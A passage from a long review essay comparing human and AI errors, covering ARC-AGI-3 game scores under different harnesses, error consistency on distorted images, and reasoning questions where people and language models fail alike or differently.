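OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model, sends the model's moves back and determines what the model can remember. The second harness, called a provider adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer built for general use. The foundation published its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness.

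| Model and month of 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best models are usually about as efficient as people once they have worked out how a game works. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more moves than people even once they could complete the games.

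### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found that, after every move, the official harness deleted the private reasoning the model had done before answering. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

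OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from move to move and, when the record became too long, summarised it (compaction) instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Whether such changes are fair depends on what they add. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, an article in The Decoder, reported the reply of François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that general settings available to every customer were acceptable but a harness made for this test was not. The foundation had good reason to worry about special harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when it used a harness built by researchers at Duke University, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The harness contained a strategy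 that people had worked out, and that strategy suited only the first game.

The foundation now reports both scores. It prefers the standard harness for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface and has to decide what to write down. The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, because the people tested in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

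For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. The foundation tested it at six settings, from no extra reasoning to the maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The model was also more than three times as fast with the adapter in the games it solved with both setups.

With the standard harness, the model depends on the notes it carries forward. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra had invented a compact notation for these notes. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the turn number, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. Other notes list the planned moves in order, or which place on the screen operates which mechanism.

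### Rules that a model can test

A model that relies on a wrong note may never discover the error, so some harnesses let the model write its theory of the game as a program. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), Fox and colleagues give a model a complete log of its moves and their results, which it can search with code. In one game, the model wrote a script that replayed every move in the log and checked whether its theory predicted the board that followed. If a prediction fails, the theory is wrong, and the log shows which move it got wrong.

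GPT-6 Astra went further when the foundation tested it with this harness. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes. It added rules for combat when it encountered guards, then a model of how patrols move, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to what Lake, Ullman and colleagues meant by model building, since the parts are explicit and GPT-6 Astra can recombine them for the next level. But the result reflects the AI and its tools together, whereas people in the tests had no computer to write programs on, or even a scratch pad.

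*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares programs with ordinary text as a form of memory. An early version of the agent summarised its experience in prose, reducing 2,416 memory entries to 106, but it couldn't check the resulting rules by running them against the record. Later versions wrote the rules as scripts instead, and could revise a rule when it failed to reproduce what had already happened.

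Small models can use this method too. Tufa Labs won an early prize in the foundation's 2026 competition with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs later won the competition with 72.6%, according to Faisal.

### Learning with fixed weights

GPT-6 Astra starts a game without knowing what the keys do, and on most levels it ends up needing fewer moves than the median person. The model's weights don't change as it plays, so this is still in-context learning, but it now collects its own examples over hundreds of moves. Hemmer and colleagues' contrast, in which a model's experience is limited to its training, therefore no longer holds within a task.

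The larger difference from people is in what carries over between games. The standard harness keeps a model's notes for one game only. The people in San Francisco played about nine games in a session, so they could get better at this kind of game as they went. A model without a saved record starts each game from the same weights, even if it has just played the same game.

Researchers in continual learning try to make such gains last from one task to the next. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and rewrite its own instructions as it plays. The model started the video games Pokémon Red and Emerald with no memories or ready-made tools, and built up its own. The software stores these outside the neural network, as do many of the systems in Hou and colleagues' survey.

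Saved notes only partly replace experience. A person who has learned to be suspicious of a certain kind of puzzle doesn't have to look up that lesson, whereas a model with thousands of notes has to find the right one and recognise that it applies. If the model summarises its notes to save space, it may lose the detail that mattered. However, a person can read and correct a model's notes much more easily than its weights.

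### How models misunderstood the games

The earlier failures show what a wrong theory of a game looks like. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays of the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. It used AI programs to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model worked out what a key did but not how to use it to complete the game. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these actions to reproduce the pattern, and scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game completed it.

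The models also mistook new games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Pong and Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. We would expect this error from a system that relies on statistical resemblance, though people also try familiar ideas on unfamiliar things.

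Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept the same theory and never recovered. A person who saw only the first result would have had no reason to doubt the model.

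The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and follow it even when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. The finding about GPT-5.5 is less certain because its reasoning wasn't visible in the normal test, so the foundation had to use a special mode.

People got stuck as well. In the painting game, two players never got past the second level, while most of those who did went on to finish. Some games were hard for both people and models. Only 2 of 14 people completed one game, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on it even with the Duke harness. These examples are far too few to estimate an error correlation, but they suggest that people could have corrected some of the models' errors in spring 2026. By autumn, the models made almost no errors that needed correcting.

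### Sample efficiency outside the games

In these games, the best models now need no more trials than people, the reverse of the Frostbite result. But the scores count only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

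The count also leaves out everything before the first move. Developers could train a model on thousands of similar games, and the foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes preparation harder. If a model has still practised on many other games, it has much more experience than its score reflects, as with the networks that learned characters from one example.

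The games also offer unusually good conditions for learning. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, the player sees it immediately, and a mistake sets the player back only a few moves. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A doctor who chooses a treatment may wait months to see whether it worked, and the patient might have recovered anyway. To learn from a few such cases, the doctor has to judge what caused each outcome without being able to rerun the case. A model's efficiency in the games is only weak evidence that it can do this.

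## Recognising distorted pictures

The games offered too few shared attempts to measure how often people and models fail on the same items. Pictures are better for this, because one person can label more than a thousand in a session and a model can label the same ones. Both make too few errors on clear photographs for a useful comparison, so since 2018 researchers at the University of Tübingen and elsewhere have used blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures.

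### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for such comparisons called error consistency. Two judges agree on an item, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency compares their observed agreement $p_{obs}$ with the agreement $p_{exp}$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}.$$

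If the judges' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, chance agreement is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Two judges who are each right on 80% of items would agree on 68% by chance, since both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. At 84% agreement, it is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a negative kappa means they share fewer errors than expected by chance. For the invented judges Ann and Ben, who were each right on 70 of 100 items, kappa with the model is 0.76 for Ann and −0.19 for Ben.

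When two judges are equally accurate, kappa also determines their oracle accuracy. They disagree on a share $(1-\kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p)$ of the items, and each is right on half of those, so at least one of them is right on

$$p + (1-\kappa)\,p(1-p).$$

In the example, this is 95% of items when kappa is 0.06 and 88% when it is 0.5. Many researchers in this field hope for a high kappa because they are looking for a model of human vision, but a low kappa is better for combining judgements.

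Kappa is harder to interpret when one judge is much more accurate than the other. Judges who are right on 90% and 30% of items must disagree on at least 60% of them, so their kappa can't exceed about 0.09, however similar they are in other ways. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one judge makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the other does. They interpret a kappa of 0.3 between equally accurate judges as what we would see if the second judge copied 30% of the first one's results and was otherwise independent.

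### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Some of the earliest evidence that people and networks use different features came from pictures with two possible answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They showed these pictures to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

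Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. The study included nine experiments, with 97 participants and 48,560 trials in total. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 42.9% for the most shape-oriented of the four networks.

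Texture is a useful clue in ordinary photographs. A network that could use only small patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct ImageNet category among its top five answers 70.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the texture of every training and test photograph with that of a random painting, this network's score fell to 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. When the ResNet-50 trained on these "stylised" photographs named either the shape or the texture in a conflict picture, it chose the shape 81% of the time. So the same type of network can learn to rely on either texture or shape.

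The researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, so the experiment measured a preference rather than mistakes. Two years later, they studied the separate question of whether this preference makes people and networks fail on different pictures.

### Comparing answers picture by picture

For the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues used ten people's answers to 1,280 conflict pictures, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. They gave the same pictures to 16 standard convolutional networks and to CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. On the conflict pictures, they counted the shape as the right answer.

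| Judges of the conflict pictures | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (a network from 2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had loops that ResNet-50 lacked and predicted activity in primate brains unusually well, yet it failed on much the same pictures as ResNet-50. In all three experiments, the networks' mistakes were more alike than people's were. The most similar pair of networks had a kappa of 0.793, although one had 121 layers and the other 18.

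The researchers concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. The near-zero kappa values are weaker evidence for this than they look. People averaged 77.5% correct on the conflict pictures and ResNet-50 got 18%, and with accuracies that far apart, kappa could hardly have exceeded 0.12. The line drawings have the same problem. Much of the result therefore just shows again that the networks answered by texture when the researchers wanted the shape.

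This low kappa would also be of little use for a joint decision, because a partner's different errors don't help much unless the partner is reasonably accurate. The figures imply that ResNet-50 was right on only about 8 in 100 of the conflict pictures that a person got wrong, or about 2 in 100 of all the conflict pictures.

### Models trained on far more pictures

By 2021, some models were accurate enough for a better comparison with people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of distorted pictures, collecting 85,120 human answers. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures, false colours, blur and several kinds of noise. Some of the models had learned from hundreds of times as many pictures as ImageNet contains.

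| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on distorted pictures | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text from the web, made the errors most like people's. Noisy Student was far more accurate than people overall, but its errors were less like theirs than ResNet-50's were, even though ResNet-50 is a much weaker model. A more accurate model therefore doesn't always make more human-like errors. A model like Noisy Student is more promising for joint decisions because it is accurate and its errors differ from people's.

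The results also depended on the distortion. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflict pictures and blur), people were more robust than the models, and more accurate models made errors more like people's. On the other 12, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. If this pattern holds elsewhere, models' errors may become more human-like as their accuracy approaches people's, but not necessarily as it improves beyond that.

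People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass. They might do better with more time. Klein and colleagues cite research by Ollikka and colleagues in which people beat deep networks at recognising objects in unusual poses when they had enough time. A radiologist can look at a scan for longer than 200 milliseconds, so the human errors in these experiments may not be the ones that matter in practice.

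### How certain are the differences?

None of these kappas originally came with a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by repeatedly resampling the recorded answers and recalculating kappa each time. In their simulations, a comparison based on 400 trials still had a 95% interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the 2021 difference in kappa between pairs of people and mixed pairs.

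Averaging over all 17 sets made the estimates more precise. People were still more consistent with each other than with the models, but many differences between individual models did not hold up. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second in similarity to human errors. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge, at an accuracy of around 75%.

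A difference of 0.2 in kappa is useful but not enormous. If two judges are each right on 70% of items, lowering their kappa by 0.2 raises their oracle accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. How much of that potential gain is realised depends on the formula used to pool human and machine labels.

### Sorting distortions by human difficulty

The 2021 averages combined mild distortions with severe ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets with 31 models and grouped the distortions by how difficult they were for people. They first converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then

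$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. Suppose that people are right on 90% of clear pictures and 70% of blurred ones, and that the standard deviation is 0.3. The converted accuracies are 2.20 and 0.85, so the score is −4.5. A certain level of blur and a certain level of noise can now count as equally hard, even though they look nothing alike.

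The scores fell into four groups: almost undistorted, moderately hard, very hard, and so distorted that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison of models, since there is no point comparing a model's errors with those of people who can't make out the pictures.

Alongside kappa, they used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two judges give the same wrong answer on the pictures they both get wrong. Like kappa, it is corrected for chance. Two people shown a blurred bear might both call it a dog, or one might call it a dog and the other a chair. Kappa treats these cases alike. The difference matters for joint decisions, because when two judges give different wrong answers, their disagreement at least shows that one of them must be wrong.

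On moderately hard pictures, people tended to fail on the same ones and often gave the same wrong answer, perhaps because of something in the picture itself. On very hard pictures, their errors varied more from person to person. A second person may therefore add little when a picture is only moderately hard.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, were the most consistently similar to people, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks were more similar to people than vision transformers were, although vision transformers were typically more accurate on nearly undistorted pictures. This is another case of a more accurate model making less human-like errors. On very hard pictures, vision transformers were more similar to people than convolutional networks were.

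An older experiment shows a disadvantage of defining difficulty by human performance. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people no longer recognised the object. The last small reduction lowered recognition by an average of 71 percentage points for people, but only 14 for computer vision programs. They concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lacked. However, *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) explains that the researchers had chosen these crops at exactly the point where people failed. On crops chosen by where a network failed, recognition dropped by a fairly large amount for the network and a small amount for people. Pictures that are moderately hard for people may likewise be easy or impossible for a particular model, which will explain some of the difference in errors.

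### Today's general-purpose models

The vision-language models in the 2026 comparison were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are much older and simpler than the models behind today's chatbots. Two other 2026 studies suggest that newer models have become more like people in some respects. One of them, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, compared people's and models' descriptions of pictures. On one set of pictures, models from before the current multimodal generation wrote worse descriptions than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while newer models described the pictures much as people did.

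*DistortBench* (2026) asked models and people to identify the distortion itself. People named the type correctly 83.6% of the time but the severity only 69.9%, and severity was also the models' main weakness. When models got the severity wrong, they usually chose too mild a level.

Both results concern kinds of error. Two judges with the same weakness can still fail on different pictures. For example, each might misjudge the severity of a different third of the pictures. But the results are evidence against the expectation that people will be strong where a model is weak.

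### What causes the difference?

The evidence is strongest for training data. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs. To test this, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks.

| Kappa with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
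| VGG-16, an older design, same training | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer, same training | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Network limited to small patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Changing a network's training pictures usually changed its errors more than changing its design did, with silhouettes as the main exception. But design mattered a good deal when it prevented the network from using large shapes.

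Quite ordinary changes to the training pictures have a large effect on whether networks rely on shape or texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, noticed that developers usually train networks on random crops of photographs, which often cut off part of the object and so make its shape less reliable. They used larger crops, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. ResNet-50's preference for shape rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. In a separate test, networks trained directly on conflict pictures learned to sort them by shape at least as easily as by texture.

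Networks with a stronger preference for shape also make errors more like people's. On the conflict pictures in the 2020 study, networks that chose the shape 21%, 35% and 81% of the time had kappas with people of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20. Part of this increase comes from the scoring. The shape counted as the right answer, so networks that chose it more often also had accuracy closer to people's.

Training data also affects how networks read charts. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (Jiang, Chao and colleagues, 2025), 800 networks and 113 people estimated the ratio between two bars in a chart. The researchers kept the test the same and varied which ratios or bar heights the networks were trained on. The networks' errors depended on how far the test values were from the training values. People have long been known to compare bars more accurately when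 the bars stand on the same baseline, but a shared baseline made hardly any difference to the networks.

Training objectives, or what the training rewards, have had less consistent effects. Among the 52 models tested in 2021, networks that learned without labels performed much like those that learned with them. In a statistical analysis of all the models, larger training sets were the clearest predictor of human-like errors. Transformers' errors were also somewhat more human-like than those of convolutional networks. Learning with or without labels had no significant effect of its own.

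CLIP's high kappa is harder to explain. Noisy Student had a training set of similar size but a much lower kappa, so the amount of data can't be the whole reason. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this hardly helped. Training a ResNet-50 with CLIP's objective gave poor results on distorted pictures. CLIP's advantage seems to come from combining its objective with a vision transformer, and perhaps from its data as well.

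Developers can also train a model directly towards human judgements of which objects are alike, as in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). Xu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that similarity to people makes models more robust. That would help a model that works alone, but the similarity could be a disadvantage in a model meant to catch a person's errors if the model also picks up the person's blind spots. Lake and Baroni's network did this with invented words when its training included human-like errors.

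In all these experiments, researchers changed how a model learns and observed how its errors changed. The results are good evidence that models make different mistakes when they learn differently. The same claim about people is an inference, because nobody can raise groups of children on different sets of images. Hermann and colleagues point out that people see objects under much more varied lighting than the photographs in large datasets show. The colour distortions and noise they used roughly imitated this variation, and made the networks rely more on shape. This is what we would expect if people's preference for shape came from experience, but it could also come from the eye, from the brain's structure, or from learning to name and handle objects.

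These experiments also provide little evidence about the two human advantages that the general argument relies on most, sample efficiency and compositional mental models. Some experiments varied how much training data the networks had, but none compared this with how few examples a person needs, or tested whether people or networks could break an object into reusable parts. A network that needed a million photographs and a child who needed far fewer might still fail on the same blurred pictures if both had come to rely on shape.

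## Answering everyday reasoning questions

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. This makes the idea that people and models make mistakes on different items harder to support with everyday reasoning questions than with distorted pictures.

### Choosing the better explanation

Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation for what we observe. If the grass is wet in the morning, it probably rained, though a neighbour may have watered it. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tested 120 people on 160 such questions, with each person answering 40. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with the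 performers having to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the worse one is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

People and eight language models answered the same questions. People were right 78.8% of the time overall. They were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on questions it got wrong, which is about what guessing would give. Similarly, people were right 84.6% of the time when at least three quarters of the models got a question right, and 48.7% of the time when at least three quarters got it wrong.

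These figures imply that R1 got about 17 of the 160 questions wrong. If people's errors had been independent of R1's, a typical person would have been right on about 13 of those 17, but was right on only about 8. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would therefore give an accuracy of about 94%, compared with 89% for R1 alone. Even this small gain would be hard to achieve, because people were close to guessing on the questions R1 got wrong.

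The models also wrote more reasoning before answering questions that took people longer, even after Arthur controlled for question length (correlations of 0.20 to 0.55). So a rule that sent a person the questions on which a model wrote the most reasoning would tend to send questions that people also find hard.

Some of the overlap may come from the questions themselves. The dataset was built by using an older language model to select pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart, and a few of the answers marked correct may be debatable. R1 made only about 17 errors, so a few such questions would make a noticeable difference.

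### One changed word

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) examined whether the same small changes in wording lead people and models to make mistakes. They tested 142 people and 46 models, 42 of them open-weight (free to download and inspect) and 4 proprietary. Their 433 prompts described everyday events, each with a blank and two options for filling it. In one prompt, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Another prompt is identical except that the soup is on the table, so it should get colder. People and models both did well on the first prompt and badly on the second.

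Even the kind of food or drink affected people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Across all the prompts, people were right 71% of the time, and Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like theirs, was right 61% of the time. The types of prompt that people found hard were mostly hard for this model too (a correlation of 0.89). A second group of people, given the same prompts, often repeated the first group's errors and wrote justifications for them, so the errors weren't just due to carelessness.

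Some of these errors may be reasonable readings. The task was to give the most likely word, and a reader could assume that the story wouldn't mention the stove unless it heated the soup. But if people and models both answer on that assumption, combining their answers won't correct the error.

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to relations that should affect the answer, such as "north of" or "south of". Others responded mainly to details that shouldn't, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the second kind reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's more than switching off the first kind or randomly chosen heads did. The models' similarity to people therefore depended on responding to irrelevant details.

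Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people, too, do much of their everyday reasoning by matching patterns. They infer this from people's answers, since nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain in the same way. But the answers fit poorly with the idea that people rely on compositional mental models. Someone who applied such a model of a kitchen would know that a stove heats only what is on it, whether that is coffee or stew.

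In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and format, Gemma 4 12B's answers correlated with an individual person's answers about as strongly as people's answers did with each other. No model came close to this with distorted pictures. But the most accurate models avoided many of the errors people made. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both resembled people less than some weaker models did. With pictures, too, once models were more accurate than people, further gains in accuracy no longer made their errors more human-like.

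### The same question or the same wrong answer

Each question in both experiments had only two possible answers, so a person and a model who were both wrong had to give the same wrong answer. With more options, they can choose different wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a person and two models each answer 100 four-option questions and get 70 right, and the person shares 20 errors with each model.

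| Person compared with | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only one right | 20 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 16 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 16 |
| Right when they agree | 60 of 76 (79%) | 60 of 64 (94%) |

The two models are equally good partners for routing, since either pair has an oracle accuracy of 80%. That accuracy depends only on which questions each judge gets wrong.

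Whether judges give the same wrong answer matters when people treat agreement as a sign of correctness. If a hospital accepts every answer on which the two judges agree and has a specialist review the rest, it accepts 16 wrong answers with Model A and only 4 with Model B. In a vote among five judges, a right answer with two votes wins if the other three judges each give a different wrong answer, but loses if all three give the same one. When people average numerical estimates, it matters instead whether the errors go in opposite directions, as in the house-price example.

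Models often choose the same wrong answers as people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 four-option exam questions. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Good exam writers base the wrong options on common misconceptions, so the overlap may reflect tempting options as much as human-like reasoning.

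The same questions aren't always hard for people and models, though. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students and found that the questions that were hard for the models matched poorly with those that were hard for real students, partly because most of the questions were easy for the models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of automated marking, found no reliable link between how much human markers disagreed about a short-answer question and how well models marked it. A model may therefore correctly answer many questions that students miss, but still give the students' most common wrong answer when it does make a mistake.

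### When the right answer is unlikely text

Some errors do seem to come from pre-training, in which language models learn to predict the next word of a text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that this should make models better at tasks that are common in text, and at questions whose correct answers are likely sequences of words, even when how common or likely they are shouldn't matter. Experiments with the models of the time confirmed this. For example, models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list formed a likely sentence.

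The effect appears in decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". A shift of 13 is common online and a shift of 12 is rare, but decoding both takes the same steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

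How common a task was affected o1's accuracy less than that of earlier models. It could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But when the researchers made the tasks harder, o1 again did better on the common versions. For instance, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

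Later studies found similar effects. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), models handled shift ciphers better when the message consisted of English words than when it was nonsense, and their accuracy fell from the first letter to the third. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), written decoding instructions helped most with uncommon shifts. Both studies included GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. A model that can write and run a short program should avoid the problem, because a program treats all shifts alike.

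McCoy and colleagues compared o1 only with other models. People would plausibly make different errors, since someone who decodes a message letter by letter has no reason to do better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. But people also guess words from their first few letters, so they too might do better when the message is a likely one.

### Questions with a trap

In early 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular example of models lacking common sense. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking because the distance was short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

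In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions with similar traps. In one, someone plans to carry water with a slotted spoon, and in another, someone plans to fill up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Numbers and practical details in each question encourage the model to calculate something. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap on 54.8% of the questions, and eight models avoided it on fewer than 30%.

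These scores exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed and then selected the ones that worked. The models often had the information needed to answer correctly. On 44% of the questions, for example, GLM-5.1 identified the trap but still went along with the request. Adding simple instructions made the models much better at avoiding the traps, so people may soon no longer be needed to catch these errors.

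Wu and colleagues gave no human score for comparison, but Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* gave one for the original question. Opper had 10,000 people choose between walking and driving, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. This was better than 48 of the 53 models, but more than a quarter of the people still made a mistake that humans supposedly don't make. The test is also only one question, as *BrainBench* (2026) points out.

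### Human errors that models avoid

Psychologists have many standard questions that lead people to a predictable wrong answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the typical human errors on classic tests. It also cites earlier research in which many of the wrong answers from models were unlike human ones. In those cases, the model had either reasoned correctly and then stated a wrong answer, or miscalculated. The newer result is hard to interpret because textbooks and websites discuss the classic questions, so the models may simply have learned the answers.

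In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models generally did better than people on tasks about cognitive biases, especially the bias of avoiding a choice just because one might regret it. People did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. The models included GPT-4o and Bard, so people's lead in reasoning may have disappeared since.

Models can also lean too far the other way. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that, on average across 30 bias questions, every model leaned against the usual human bias. The exception was anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without extra reasoning. If a person and a model lean in opposite directions, averaging their estimates could give a better answer than either alone, but with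 anchoring the average would keep the error they share.

### Errors that models share with each other

Checking an important answer with a second model from another company helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

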